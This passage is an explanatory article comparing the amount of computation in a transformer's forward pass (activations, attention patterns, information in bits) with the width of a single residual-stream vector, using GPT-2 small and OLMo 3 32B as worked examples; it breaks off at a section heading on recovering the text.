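# The size of a transformer's computation compared with the width of its residual stream

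## What is a transformer's state, and what is one residual-stream vector?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. To make a prediction, a transformer computes a very large number of intermediate values in every layer and at every position in the text. At each position, the results pass from one layer to the next in a fixed-length list of numbers called the residual stream. This list is small compared with the computation around it, which raises the question of whether one such list could hold a complete account of that computation. The answer bears on how much a model could represent or report of its own workings.

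### One short text, step by step

A typical language model is a decoder-only transformer, which reads from left to right and adds one piece of text at a time. The example text here is "Michael Jordan plays", which Beckmann (2026) follows through an idealized model in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*. The example sizes come from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. Oskin (2026) used its layout to train a new model for study in *Through the Looking Glass*.

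The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each word here is one token. The model looks up a list of 768 numbers for each token in a learned table, the embedding matrix, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The three sums are the first contents of three residual streams, one per position. The length of each list, 768, is the model's width, d. A residual vector is the contents of one stream at one layer.

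Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions using parallel attention heads, 12 per layer in this layout. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the steps in *Speech and Language Processing*. At every position, a head multiplies the residual vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of the query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of each position j up to and including i, and divides it by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights αᵢⱼ that sum to one, called the head's attention pattern at position i. The head then adds up the values using these weights, Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, and a final matrix converts the result back to 768 numbers. In Beckmann's example, one head moves information from "Michael" to "Jordan".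 Information can't move the other way because no position can draw on a later one.

The second block, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It expands the residual vector to 3,072 numbers, passes each through a nonlinear function, and reduces the results to 768 numbers. Each of the 3,072 units is a neuron, and the outputs of the nonlinear function are the MLP activations. In the idealized model, the MLP at "Jordan" combines the two names into one feature for the basketball player and retrieves associations such as "plays basketball". A head in a later layer copies these associations to the position of "plays".

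Both blocks add to the residual vector and leave the old contents in the sum. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write layer l as two additions, where h is the residual vector and Norm is a rescaling step:

ĥₗ = hₗ + Attentionₗ(Norm(hₗ))

hₗ₊₁ = ĥₗ + MLPₗ(Norm(ĥₗ))

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual vector at "plays" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the software picks a token, here probably "basketball". The new token then becomes the model's input at the fourth position.

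Most of the numbers computed for that choice have no further use once the model moves on. The software keeps every layer's keys and values in the key-value cache, because later positions compare their queries with those keys and draw on those values. It discards the queries, attention patterns, MLP activations and residual vectors. Developers also compress the stored keys and values. For a text of a million tokens, this helps cut the cache of the larger DeepSeek V4 model to a tenth of its predecessor's (DeepSeek, 2026).

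The cache also has a restriction, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. A head in layer 3 can draw only on what earlier positions held when they reached layer 3. If the model computes something useful at the position of "Jordan" in a later layer, a layer-3 head at "plays" must compute it again or do without it. The last MLP block's output at a position can affect later positions only through the choice of token, because no attention block comes after it.

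### The full forward state

The full forward state consists of every residual vector, query, key, value, attention pattern and MLP activation, in every layer and at every position of the context, including positions that hold the model's own output. It also includes discarded values, because they were part of the computation.

The model's state excludes its weights, the learned matrices, because they are the same for every text and so cannot distinguish one run from another. Beckmann suggests a parallel with two ways of believing something. The weights store the link from Michael Jordan to basketball even while the model processes a cake recipe, much as a person believes many things without having them in mind. Activations resemble the beliefs a person has in mind at the moment, and a record of the model's state includes only the activations. Excluding the weights also makes it easier for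 a residual vector to capture the complete state, because anyone reconstructing the state from the vector can use the weights without having to recover them from it.

### A narrow channel with many users

Most researchers now use the account of the residual stream that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in the Anthropic paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Heads and neurons "read" from it by multiplying its contents by their input weights, and "write" to it by adding their output. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, expresses the residual vector at position i as the exact sum of the token's embedding, the position's embedding, and everything that the heads and neurons of earlier layers have written there. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a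 proposition that components in different layers or positions can communicate only through the residual stream. This includes communication through attention, because the model computes attention's keys and values from residual vectors.

The vector at a position therefore accumulates much more than a description of one word. Jurafsky and Martin give the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". Here "it" refers to the chicken if the next words are "was too tired" and to the road if they are "was too wide". A model that reads from left to right computes its vector at "it" without access to those words, so the vector may have to carry some information about both the chicken and the road.

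Elhage and colleagues illustrate the crowding with a calculation. Each of the stream's d numbers is one dimension, and an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 25 such blocks have written to the stream, and together they have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. About as many neurons in the layers above will read from it.

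That ratio counts the components that use the channel but doesn't measure how much each has to send. The problem may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. First, a vector can hold many features along directions that are almost at right angles, which is called superposition. Wang notes that a stream of d dimensions can hold far more than d such directions. Second, Oskin found that three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear function of what the layer received, which suggests that much of what layers write maintains the stream and adds little new content. But Oskin's GPT-2-sized model also used only about a quarter of its width, the same quarter at every depth, so the working channel was narrower than its nominal size.

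Some recent models widen the residual stream. DeepSeek-V4 uses a design called hyper-connections, in which each position carries several parallel streams and each block takes in a weighted mixture of them that is still d numbers long. *LLM Architecture Gallery* also lists a four-stream design for Tencent's Hy4. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and four streams of width 4,096. A typical block effectively used about two of the four, with different streams dominant at different depths. The other two still mattered, because perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 12 to 14% when the researchers restricted every block to its two largest reading or writing weights. With three weights, it rose by at most 2.7%.

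*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) observes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream, so they do not carry over directly to these models. In a comparison with the full forward state, the fair equivalent of one residual vector is all four streams at a position, or 16,384 numbers in V4-Flash. This fourfold increase is small compared with a mismatch on the scale of 100 to 1.

### Deleting old contents

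Anything a component adds to the stream persists until another component cancels it by reading it and writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues reported hints that some components do this, perhaps to free space, and called it "memory management". Their evidence came from the weights. Some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, and some heads attend mainly to their own position and appear to write back the reverse of what they read there. The team cautioned that these components might delete information only in particular circumstances.

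In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) followed the output of one head in the first layer of a four-layer model with a width of 512. The output stayed in the stream almost intact through the second layer. In the third, six of the eight heads together cancelled about 91% of it. To check that these heads were responding to that output, the researchers removed it from those heads' input. About 91% of the first head's output then survived the third layer's attention block, compared with 12% normally. This is good evidence that deletion happens, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it comes from one head in one small model.

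In larger models the evidence is less direct, and two studies disagree about where deletion takes place. Csordás and colleagues compared what each layer of Llama 3.1 70B adds with what the stream already holds, using ten mathematics problems. After the first few layers, layers in the first half of the model mostly wrote against the existing contents, while those in the second half mostly reinforced them. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) reports nearly the opposite order in 12 smaller models. Neurons that strengthen what they detect dominate the early and middle layers, while later layers tend towards neurons that weaken it.

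The measurements differ enough that both could be right. Gerstner and Schütze looked at the weights of MLP neurons, whether or not they fire on a given text. Csordás and colleagues measured the combined output of attention and MLP on real inputs, and they note that their method misses new features that a layer writes while it erases others. It would probably also miss a small, precise deletion of the kind Janiak and colleagues found.

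Old content can also become hard to retrieve even when nothing deletes it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that the norm (length) of the residual vector grows exponentially from layer to layer in several models, so early contributions become a shrinking share of the total. As *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the result, features from many layers back are still in the sum but "no longer individually addressable". Layer 30 receives only the current total, not layer 3's separate output, and many different sets of additions could in principle produce the same total.

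### A catalogue number and a summary

The residual stream is narrow, and later layers can cancel or obscure what it holds. Whether it can still carry a complete account of everything computed around it depends on what "carry" means, and two meanings are easy to confuse.

A library can give every book a unique catalogue number. The number is short and contains none of the plot, but anyone with access to the shelves can use it to find the exact text. The number of digits needed depends on how many books there might be, not on their length. A reader can learn something about a book from a summary without going to the shelves, but the summary leaves out most of the book, and two similar novels might share one.

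An identifying representation is a vector that differs for every possible full forward state, so a strong enough decoder with access to the weights could recover the state from it. The decoder can be slow and need not be part of the model. A readable representation is a vector from which the model's own remaining layers can extract facts about the state and use them. A complete self-representation is a representation inside the model that leaves out nothing of the full forward state. It could be complete in the identifying sense even if almost none of it were readable.

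What we can read from a residual vector depends heavily on the decoder. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, gives an example using Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens, a common tool, applies the unembedding matrix to a residual vector from an intermediate layer, as if no layers remained. It showed "spider" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens, a newer tool, first corrects for the average effect of the remaining layers. It showed "spiders" at layer 21, so the information was already in the vector there, even though the logit lens did not show it.

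Neither tool proves that the model used "spider"; researchers have to intervene to show that. In an experiment described in the article, Anthropic's researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 legs to 6. Later layers had evidently read that item. But this was one item, and a completely readable vector would have to make every attention pattern and MLP activation available in the same way. It would also need later layers to read it. After the last layer only the unembedding matrix remains, and it can extract just the scores for the next token.

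## How many numbers does a forward pass produce for each number in the vector?

A forward pass is one run of a model over a text. The number count compares all the values produced in that run with the d numbers in a single residual vector, and calculating it requires only the model's dimensions and simple algebra. The result shows how many numbers the vector would lack if every value needed its own, which is the most literal way to make a complete representation readable.

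### One layer at a time

Take one position in one layer of a GPT-2-style model. The residual stream's contents after each of the two blocks make 2d numbers.

Each of the layer's H attention heads computes a query, a key and a value, each h numbers long. GPT-2 divides its width evenly among its heads, so H·h = d, and the queries, keys and values together come to 3d numbers. Each head then computes a weighted sum of values, also h numbers long, which adds d across all heads. The MLP has four neurons for every number in the residual vector, so its activations add 4d. The total is 2d + 3d + d + 4d = 10d.

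The attention patterns need a separate count because they grow with the text. A head has one weight at the first position, two at the second, and i at position i. Over n positions it computes 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2 weights, and a layer with H heads computes H times as many. A model with L layers therefore produces

L · [10dn + H·n(n+1)/2] numbers.

Dividing by d converts this into residual vectors' worth of numbers. Since H/d = 1/h, the result is

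L·n·(10 + (n+1)/(2h)).

Training software has to keep many intermediate values in memory until it has worked out how to adjust the weights. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2022) lists what one layer stores for this purpose. Apart from the attention patterns, the total is 34 bytes per position for each unit of width. Two of those bytes hold masks for dropout, a training technique that switches off values at random. The other 32 hold 16 numbers at two bytes each, which makes 16d numbers per position across the full width. Of these, 10d are the numbers listed above. The other 6d are the neurons' values before the nonlinear function (4d) and the rescaled copies of the residual vector that the two blocks take as input (2d).

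Choosing to leave out those 6d numbers makes the computation look smaller relative to the vector. They are intermediate steps toward values already in the count, and including them would raise the total for GPT-2 small at full length by a third. The count also stops at the last layer, so it excludes GPT-2's final step, which computes a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. Those scores would add the equivalent of 65 vectors at every position.

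### Width, depth and context

The formula does not depend on the width d. If GPT-2 small's width were doubled from 768 to 1,536, and each layer had 24 heads of 64 numbers instead of 12, the residual vector would hold twice as many numbers. Each layer would also compute twice as many queries, keys, values, activations and attention weights, so the vector could hold only the same fraction of them as before. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway up a 50-layer model there are 100 neurons for every dimension of the residual stream. This ratio is also the same at any width, because it is 25 layers times 4 neurons per dimension in each layer.

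The cancellation depends on designers adding heads while keeping the size of each head fixed, which is roughly what they do. Elhage and colleagues note that heads often work with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream ranges from hundreds of dimensions to tens of thousands. If the designer doubled the size of each head instead, the attention-pattern term would halve and the 10 would not change.

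Hyper-connections, which use several parallel residual streams, are an exception. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes them as separating the capacity of the residual stream from the size of a layer's input. Four streams quadruple the vector but leave the queries, keys, values and neurons the same size, and training a model this way took only 6.7% longer. In a GPT-2-style layer with four streams, the two updates to the stream would produce 8d numbers, and everything else except the attention patterns would still produce 8d. That total of 16d is 4 numbers for each number in the 4d vector, down from 10 with a single stream. The attention patterns would also add a quarter as many numbers for each number in the vector.

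More streams would lower the ratio further, but never below 2 per layer, because the full forward state includes the stream's successive contents, which widen with the stream. Zhao and colleagues recorded the streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at two sites in every layer, and each site has its own set of contents at every position.

Depth is a multiplier in the formula. Each extra layer adds ten vectors' worth of numbers per position, plus its attention patterns, but does not make the vector larger.

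Apart from the attention patterns, the count grows in proportion to context length, with each new token adding another 10L vectors' worth of numbers. The attention patterns grow with the square of context length, because each new token attends to one more position than the token before it. They contain more numbers than everything else combined when (n+1)/(2h) exceeds 10, at about n = 20h. That is 1,280 tokens for heads of 64 numbers and 2,560 for heads of 128, a few pages of text.

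Researchers ran into this crossover before large language models were common. *Blockwise Self-Attention for Long Document Understanding* (2019) reports the memory used in training BERT-Base, whose heads are 64 numbers wide. Every position in BERT-Base draws on all the others, including later ones, so a head has n weights at each position and the formula's crossover falls from 20h to 10h, or 640 tokens. The researchers kept the total number of tokens on each processor at 4,096 and varied the length of the texts. The quadratic part of the memory took 3.66 GB at 512 tokens and 7.32 GB at 1,024, while the rest stayed at 4.83 GB. The two parts would have been equal at about 675 tokens, close to the formula's 640. Some of that agreement must be luck, since training memory includes dropout masks and other items that the formula omits, but the quadratic term was clearly a practical burden at quite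 short lengths.

### GPT-2 small by hand

GPT-2 small divides its width of 768 among 12 heads, so h = 64, and Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation gives its maximum context as 1,024 positions.

At one position, each layer produces 10 × 768 = 7,680 numbers apart from the attention patterns. Twelve layers produce 92,160, or 120 for each number in the residual vector. For the three tokens of "Michael Jordan plays", the total is 360 times the size of one residual vector. At this length, the attention patterns add only 864 numbers, a little more than one vector, because each of the model's 144 heads has 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 weights.

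At the full context of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives

12 × 1,024 × (10 + 1,025/128) = 12,288 × 18.008 ≈ 221,000 vectors.

The forward pass produces about 170 million numbers, compared with 768 in the vector. Attention patterns make up 44% of the 170 million. They would reach half at 1,280 tokens, but the model's limit is 1,024.

The count rises from about 120 vectors' worth of numbers at the first position to 312 at the last, because each attention head computes one weight at the first position and 1,024 at the last. Late in a long text, the computation at a residual vector's own position is therefore larger, and there is also more text before it.

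### A modern example: OLMo 3 32B

OLMo 3 32B is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which has published the weights from every stage of its training. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) chose it for that reason in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, which tests whether a model can tell which part of its own processing someone has disturbed. It is also convenient for counting the numbers a forward pass produces, because its published configuration differs from GPT-2's in the ways that are now common.

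*Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' technical report, gives 64 layers, a width of 5,120 and 40 query heads, so h is again the width divided by the number of heads, 128. The report's table of dimensions omits the size of the MLP, but the report describes the model's settings as largely identical to those of OLMo 2. The Hugging Face configuration file for the 32B version of OLMo 2 specifies 27,648 neurons per layer, and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same figure to count the model's neurons. The figure also fits the "32B" in the newer model's name, since with an MLP of that size the weight matrices have 32.2 billion entries in total.

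Two adjustments change the 10d. The MLP uses a gated design called SwiGLU, which *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a different model, describes in terms of three matrices. One matrix computes a gate for each neuron and another computes an ordinary value. The layer applies a nonlinear function to the gate and multiplies the result by the value, and the third matrix brings the products back to the width of the stream. If we count only the product for each neuron, the MLP contributes 27,648 numbers, or 5.4d. Counting the two factors as well would add 10.8d and roughly double the layer's total, so the choice of what to count matters more here than in GPT-2.

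The other adjustment lowers the count. The 40 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, five heads to a set, so keys and values together take 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers, or 0.4d, where GPT-2's layout would need 2d. Sharing does not reduce the number of attention patterns, because each of the 40 heads still computes its own weights by comparing its own query with the keys.

| Numbers at one position in one layer | GPT-2 small | OLMo 3 32B |
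|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after each block | 2d | 2d |
| Queries | d | d |
| Keys and values | 2d | 0.4d |
| Head outputs | d | d |
| MLP activations | 4d | 5.4d |
| Total without attention patterns | 10d | 9.8d |

OLMo 3 32B's larger MLP increases the count per layer, but its shared keys and values reduce it by nearly the same amount. At each position, its 64 layers produce about 627 numbers for each number in the vector, compared with 120 for GPT-2 small. Almost all of the difference comes from OLMo's additional layers.

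The attention patterns are harder to count because three of every four layers use a sliding window. In those 48 layers, a head can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. A configuration file for the model on Hugging Face shows three sliding-window layers followed by a full-attention layer, and a maximum context of 65,536 tokens.

At that length, a head in one of the 16 full-attention layers has on average 65,537/2 weights per position. Dividing by h = 128 gives 256 vectors' worth for the layer. A head in a sliding layer has at most 4,096 weights, and slightly fewer on average because the first positions have less text behind them, which works out at 31 vectors' worth. The total per position is

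64 × 9.8 + 16 × 256 + 48 × 31 ≈ 6,211 vectors.

Multiplied by 65,536 positions, this comes to about 407 million vectors, or 2.1 trillion numbers. Attention patterns make up 90% of the total, and the 16 full-attention layers alone account for about two thirds of it. If all 64 layers had full attention, the total would be 1.1 billion vectors.

| Model and context | Without patterns (vectors) | Attention patterns (vectors) | Total (vectors) |
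|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 3 tokens | 360 | 1 | 361 |
| GPT-2 small, 1,024 tokens | 123,000 | 98,000 | 221,000 |
| OLMo 3 32B, 200 tokens | 125,000 | 10,000 | 135,000 |
| OLMo 3 32B, 8,192 tokens | 5.1 million | 13.6 million | 18.8 million |
| OLMo 3 32B, 65,536 tokens | 41 million | 366 million | 407 million |

The row for 200 tokens shows the rough scale of experiments on short prompts, such as the nine numbered sentences and a question that Rubin and colleagues used. Even at that length, the forward pass produces about 135,000 numbers for each number in one residual vector at the final token. Attention patterns become the larger part of the total at about 2,500 tokens, well before the sliding window starts to limit them.

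### Experts that do not run

Many recent models use a mixture of experts. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts don't run for that token, so they add no numbers to the full forward state.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists OLMoE-1B-7B, an earlier Ai2 model, as having a width of 2,048 and 64 experts per layer with 1,024 neurons each, of which 8 experts run for each token. Each layer therefore stores weights for 65,536 neurons, or 32d, but computes activations for only 8,192, or 4d, the same proportion as in GPT-2. As in GPT-2, the heads do not share keys and values, so each layer also produces 10d numbers in total, plus 64 router scores. IBM's much smaller Granite 3.0-1B-A400M has a width of 1,024 and runs 8 of 32 experts with 512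 neurons each, which also gives 4d activations.

The number of weights in such a model is therefore a poor guide to the size of its state. OLMoE has 6.9 billion weights and uses 1.3 billion for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses a much smaller share, 49 billion of 1.6 trillion, or about 3%. Choosing the experts is part of the computation and belongs in the count, but it adds only one score per expert. In the first few layers of the V4 models, DeepSeek replaced learned routing with a fixed rule that assigns experts based on the token's identity.

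Dense models (those without experts) vary more than these two examples suggest. Using the same table of dimensions, the count excluding attention patterns is 10.2d per layer for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7.5d for Qwen 3 8B, whose MLP is only three times its width. Muse Glimmer 30B has a still lower count, roughly 6.3d. Its residual stream has a width of 6,656, but its 32 heads of 128 numbers span only 4,096, so H·h is less than d. Its queries and head outputs are each 0.62d, its two sets of keys and values total less than 0.1d, and its MLP is about three times the width. For the attention patterns in such a model, H/d replaces 1/h in the formula, giving 1/208 here instead of 1/128.

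All of these fall between about 6d and 10d, so the 10 in the formula is a reasonable, if slightly high, round figure for models of several designs. Depth and context length affect the result far more than this factor does.

### Attempts to escape the quadratic term

Computing an attention weight for every pair of positions takes a lot of computation, and developers have found several ways to compute fewer. Muse Glimmer uses three sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer, as OLMo 3 does, but with a shorter window of 2,048 tokens. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes five sliding-window layers for each full one. The full layers in models like these still produce a quadratic term, which is smaller than if every layer used full attention but still dominates once the text is long enough.

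DeepSeek's V4 models compress the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry. Some layers attend to a selection of the compressed entries, while others compress more heavily and attend to all of them. A head computes a weight for each entry it uses, not for each token. In the layers that attend to all the entries, the number of weights still grows with the square of the context length, but it is smaller by the compression factor.

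Qwen3.5 departs further from the formula. In the configurations listed in *ArchSpace* (2026), three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, which has no attention patterns. Such a layer updates a fixed-size memory at each token, so its contribution to the count grows only in proportion to the length of the text. In the largest configuration listed, with 2.64 billion parameters, each DeltaNet layer has 32 value heads, and each head's memory is a 128-by-128 matrix, which makes 524,288 numbers per token. A full-attention layer in the same model has 16 heads and would need 32,768 tokens of context to compute that many attention weights at one position. If every updated memory counts as a computed value, replacing attention patterns with a recurrent memory makes the full forward state larger for short texts and smaller for very long ones.

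### Counting the same thing twice

The count includes every value separately, although most are not independent of the others. Attention patterns are the clearest case, because a head's queries and keys determine its pattern exactly. At 65,536 tokens, a head in a full-attention layer of OLMo 3 32B has an average of about 32,800 weights per position, all calculated from one query and one key per position, each with 128 numbers.

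FlashAttention, a program for computing attention efficiently, works through the text in blocks and adds up each head's output as it goes, so it never writes the full table of weights to memory. When training requires the weights again, it recalculates them from the stored queries, keys and values. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports that this uses 10 to 20 times less memory, depending on the length of the text, and that memory use grows in proportion to the context rather than its square. FlashAttention still compares every query with every earlier key, so the computation remains quadratic, as *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention* (2026) points out. Because the program rescales a running total during the forward pass and normalises only at the end, a final attention weight may never exist as a separate number.

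The attention patterns are arguably still worth counting. They record which earlier words each head drew on, and an account of the computation without them would omit much of what people might want to know. The model's later layers cannot recompute the patterns from all the original queries and keys, so the larger figures are the relevant ones for a readable representation. These are 221,000 vectors for GPT-2 small and 407 million for OLMo 3 32B at full context.

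A representation that identifies the state can omit anything its decoder can calculate. Omitting the attention patterns removes the quadratic term and reduces the counts to 123,000 vectors for GPT-2 small and 41 million for OLMo 3 32B. Within a layer, the queries, keys, values, head outputs and MLP activations can all be calculated from the weights and the residual vectors entering the layer. Storing only the contents of the residual stream therefore leaves 2 vectors per layer at each position, or 24 for GPT-2 small and 128 for OLMo 3 32B. Each layer's contents can in turn be calculated from those of the layer below, down to the embeddings, so the text's tokens determine the entire state.

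## How much information do those numbers contain?

The tokens and the weights determine the full forward state, so most of its numbers are redundant. Counting them is therefore a poor way to judge whether a single vector could identify the state. The information count instead uses bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify the actual state among all those possible with the model's weights.

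### One token's worth per position

With a vocabulary of V tokens there are Vⁿ possible texts of n tokens. Each text produces one state, so there are at most Vⁿ states, and it takes

log₂(Vⁿ) = n·log₂(V) bits

to give each of them its own number. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens comes to 15.6 bits per token, or about 16,000 bits for the full context of 1,024 tokens. That is 2 kilobytes. Including all the shorter texts as well adds less than a thousandth of a bit.

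This formula doesn't include the model's width or depth, because the same tokens determine the numbers that extra layers compute.

The key-value cache shows how large the redundancy is. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models of up to 4 billion parameters. They recomputed every cached key and value in the full-attention layers from the residual stream, and the results matched bit for bit. In sliding-window layers, the keys also depend on a token's place in the window. Each model generated the same 30 tokens with the cache as without it under greedy decoding, which always chooses the highest-scoring token. Gemma 3 4B's cache takes up 136 kilobytes, or 1.1 million bits, per token, but each new token adds at most 18 bits of information because the vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens.

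### Sampling and rounding

Language models usually draw the next token at random from their output probabilities. The draw affects the state only through the chosen token, which joins the context and is counted in n, so the bound is unchanged. Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the generated tokens, so they add no information. If a model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens reads a 1,000-token prompt and then writes 100,000 tokens greedily, about 17,000 bits are enough to identify the whole state, including the length of the reply.

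Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast inference software chooses this order according to the shape of the batch, the group of requests it processes together. The same prompt can therefore give slightly different numbers when processed alone or with other requests. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last bit can change which one the model picks. Willison, a software developer, quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion that runs differ mainly because server load, and with it batch size, varies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found that results varied in a common 16-bit format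 but hardly at all with 32-bit numbers.

A changed token doesn't affect the bound, because it appears in the text. But differences in the last bits require extra information, because the tokens alone then don't determine the state exactly. If the software could have processed the whole text in any of a million ways, specifying which one takes 20 more bits, slightly more than a single token takes. But the batch can change with every generated token, so the extra bits can add up. With 16 distinguishable orders of addition at each step, they could reach 4 bits per generated token.

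Operators can remove this uncertainty with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such software. It ran about 34% slower on average, and a fixed random seed made even sampled text reproducible. With this kind of setup n·log₂(V) holds exactly, and otherwise it leaves out only rounding noise.

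### Why different prompts give different vectors

Since the text determines the state, a vector that identifies the text also identifies the state. Only the vector at the last position could identify the whole text, because vectors at earlier positions do not depend on the tokens that follow them. It could do so only after the first attention block, because before then it contains information about only its own token and position.

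In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a decoder-only transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that it gives different last-token vectors for different prompts. This is not obvious, because many steps in a transformer can turn different inputs into the same output. Normalisation, for example, removes differences in length between vectors that point in the same direction.

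The paper's title caused some confusion. In the blog post *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, Lozeve recalls thousands of social media users posting ChatGPT screenshots that supposedly disproved the paper. The theorem is about the vectors from which the model computes its answer. Two prompts can easily produce the same answer, because many different vectors lead to the word "yes".

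The proof holds the prompts fixed and varies the weights. It relies on real-analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so is any function built from real-analytic functions by adding, multiplying, dividing (if the denominator is never zero) or applying one to the result of another. Standard transformer components are all of this kind, so for each prompt s, the last-token vector r(s; θ) is a real-analytic function of the weights θ.

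Take two different prompts, s and s′, and the squared distance between their vectors:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide (share a vector) when h(θ) = 0. A real-analytic function that is zero throughout some region, however small, is zero everywhere. So the two prompts collide either for every choice of weights or only on a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume in the space of weights, just as a curve takes up no area in a plane.

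To rule out the first possibility, we need only one example of weights that give the prompts different vectors. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, we can switch off attention and the MLPs so that the vector contains only the embeddings of the last token and its position, and choose embeddings that make the vectors differ. If the prompts differ only in earlier tokens, we can make one head at the last position attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy the token there.

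Developers start training from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution, so the probability that the weights fall in a given set of measure zero is zero. This holds for all pairs of prompts together, because a finite vocabulary and context length allow only finitely many pairs, and the union of finitely many sets of measure zero also has measure zero.

Training changes the weights, but the probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of steps. One step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size and L is the training loss. This map is also real-analytic, and it is locally invertible outside a set of measure zero, so it cannot flatten a region of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume. The argument also works when each step uses only a small batch of the training data.

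Exceptions are possible. Two tokens with identical embeddings would be interchangeable, and the proof does not cover non-analytic activation functions such as ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models and found that all of them use analytic activation functions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to individual layers, showing that at each layer, either every choice of weights produces a collision somewhere or almost none does. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the result from the final vector to the model's output probabilities.

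The proof relies on real numbers with unlimited decimal places. Even one such number can encode any text, so the proof doesn't require a wide vector, and the theorem doesn't establish how large a vector needs to be. It also gives no minimum distance between vectors, so two of them could differ only in the fiftieth decimal place.

### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues measured the distances between last-token vectors in six models, counting the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families as one each. They collected 100,000 prompts from sources including Wikipedia, web pages and Python code, and compared the vectors of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion comparisons for each layer of each model. No two vectors came within 10⁻⁶ of each other, the threshold for a collision. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

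They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest and added every token in the vocabulary to each one. For Gemma 3 1B this gave about 343 billion pairs, and again none collided.

A smaller test reveals more about what the vector retains. The researchers took 10,000 random 50-token passages and ended each with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" whatever the passage was about, but in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest vectors were still 6.2 apart. The vector evidently kept traces of the earlier text that the model did not need for its prediction.

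Hundreds of billions of pairs are still a tiny sample of the possible pairs, and there is reason to expect that some unusual texts will have the same vector after rounding. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeating the last token of a text once more changes the final vector less and less as the text grows, as long as information about position fades with distance. Eventually the change is too small for 16-bit numbers to represent. This is compatible with the injectivity theorem, since two vectors can be arbitrarily close without being equal.

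The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama and Mistral resemble this case. Most of the close pairs they examined were pieces of code that differed only in the number of blank lines at the end. The paper prints one such pair from each model, with last-layer vectors 1.27 apart in Llama and 1.15 apart in Mistral. Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in a zero. It started to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits. A hint to check carefully improved the answers considerably, so the model must still have had some information about the zero, and its errors are weaker evidence of a collision than they seem.

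### Recovering the text

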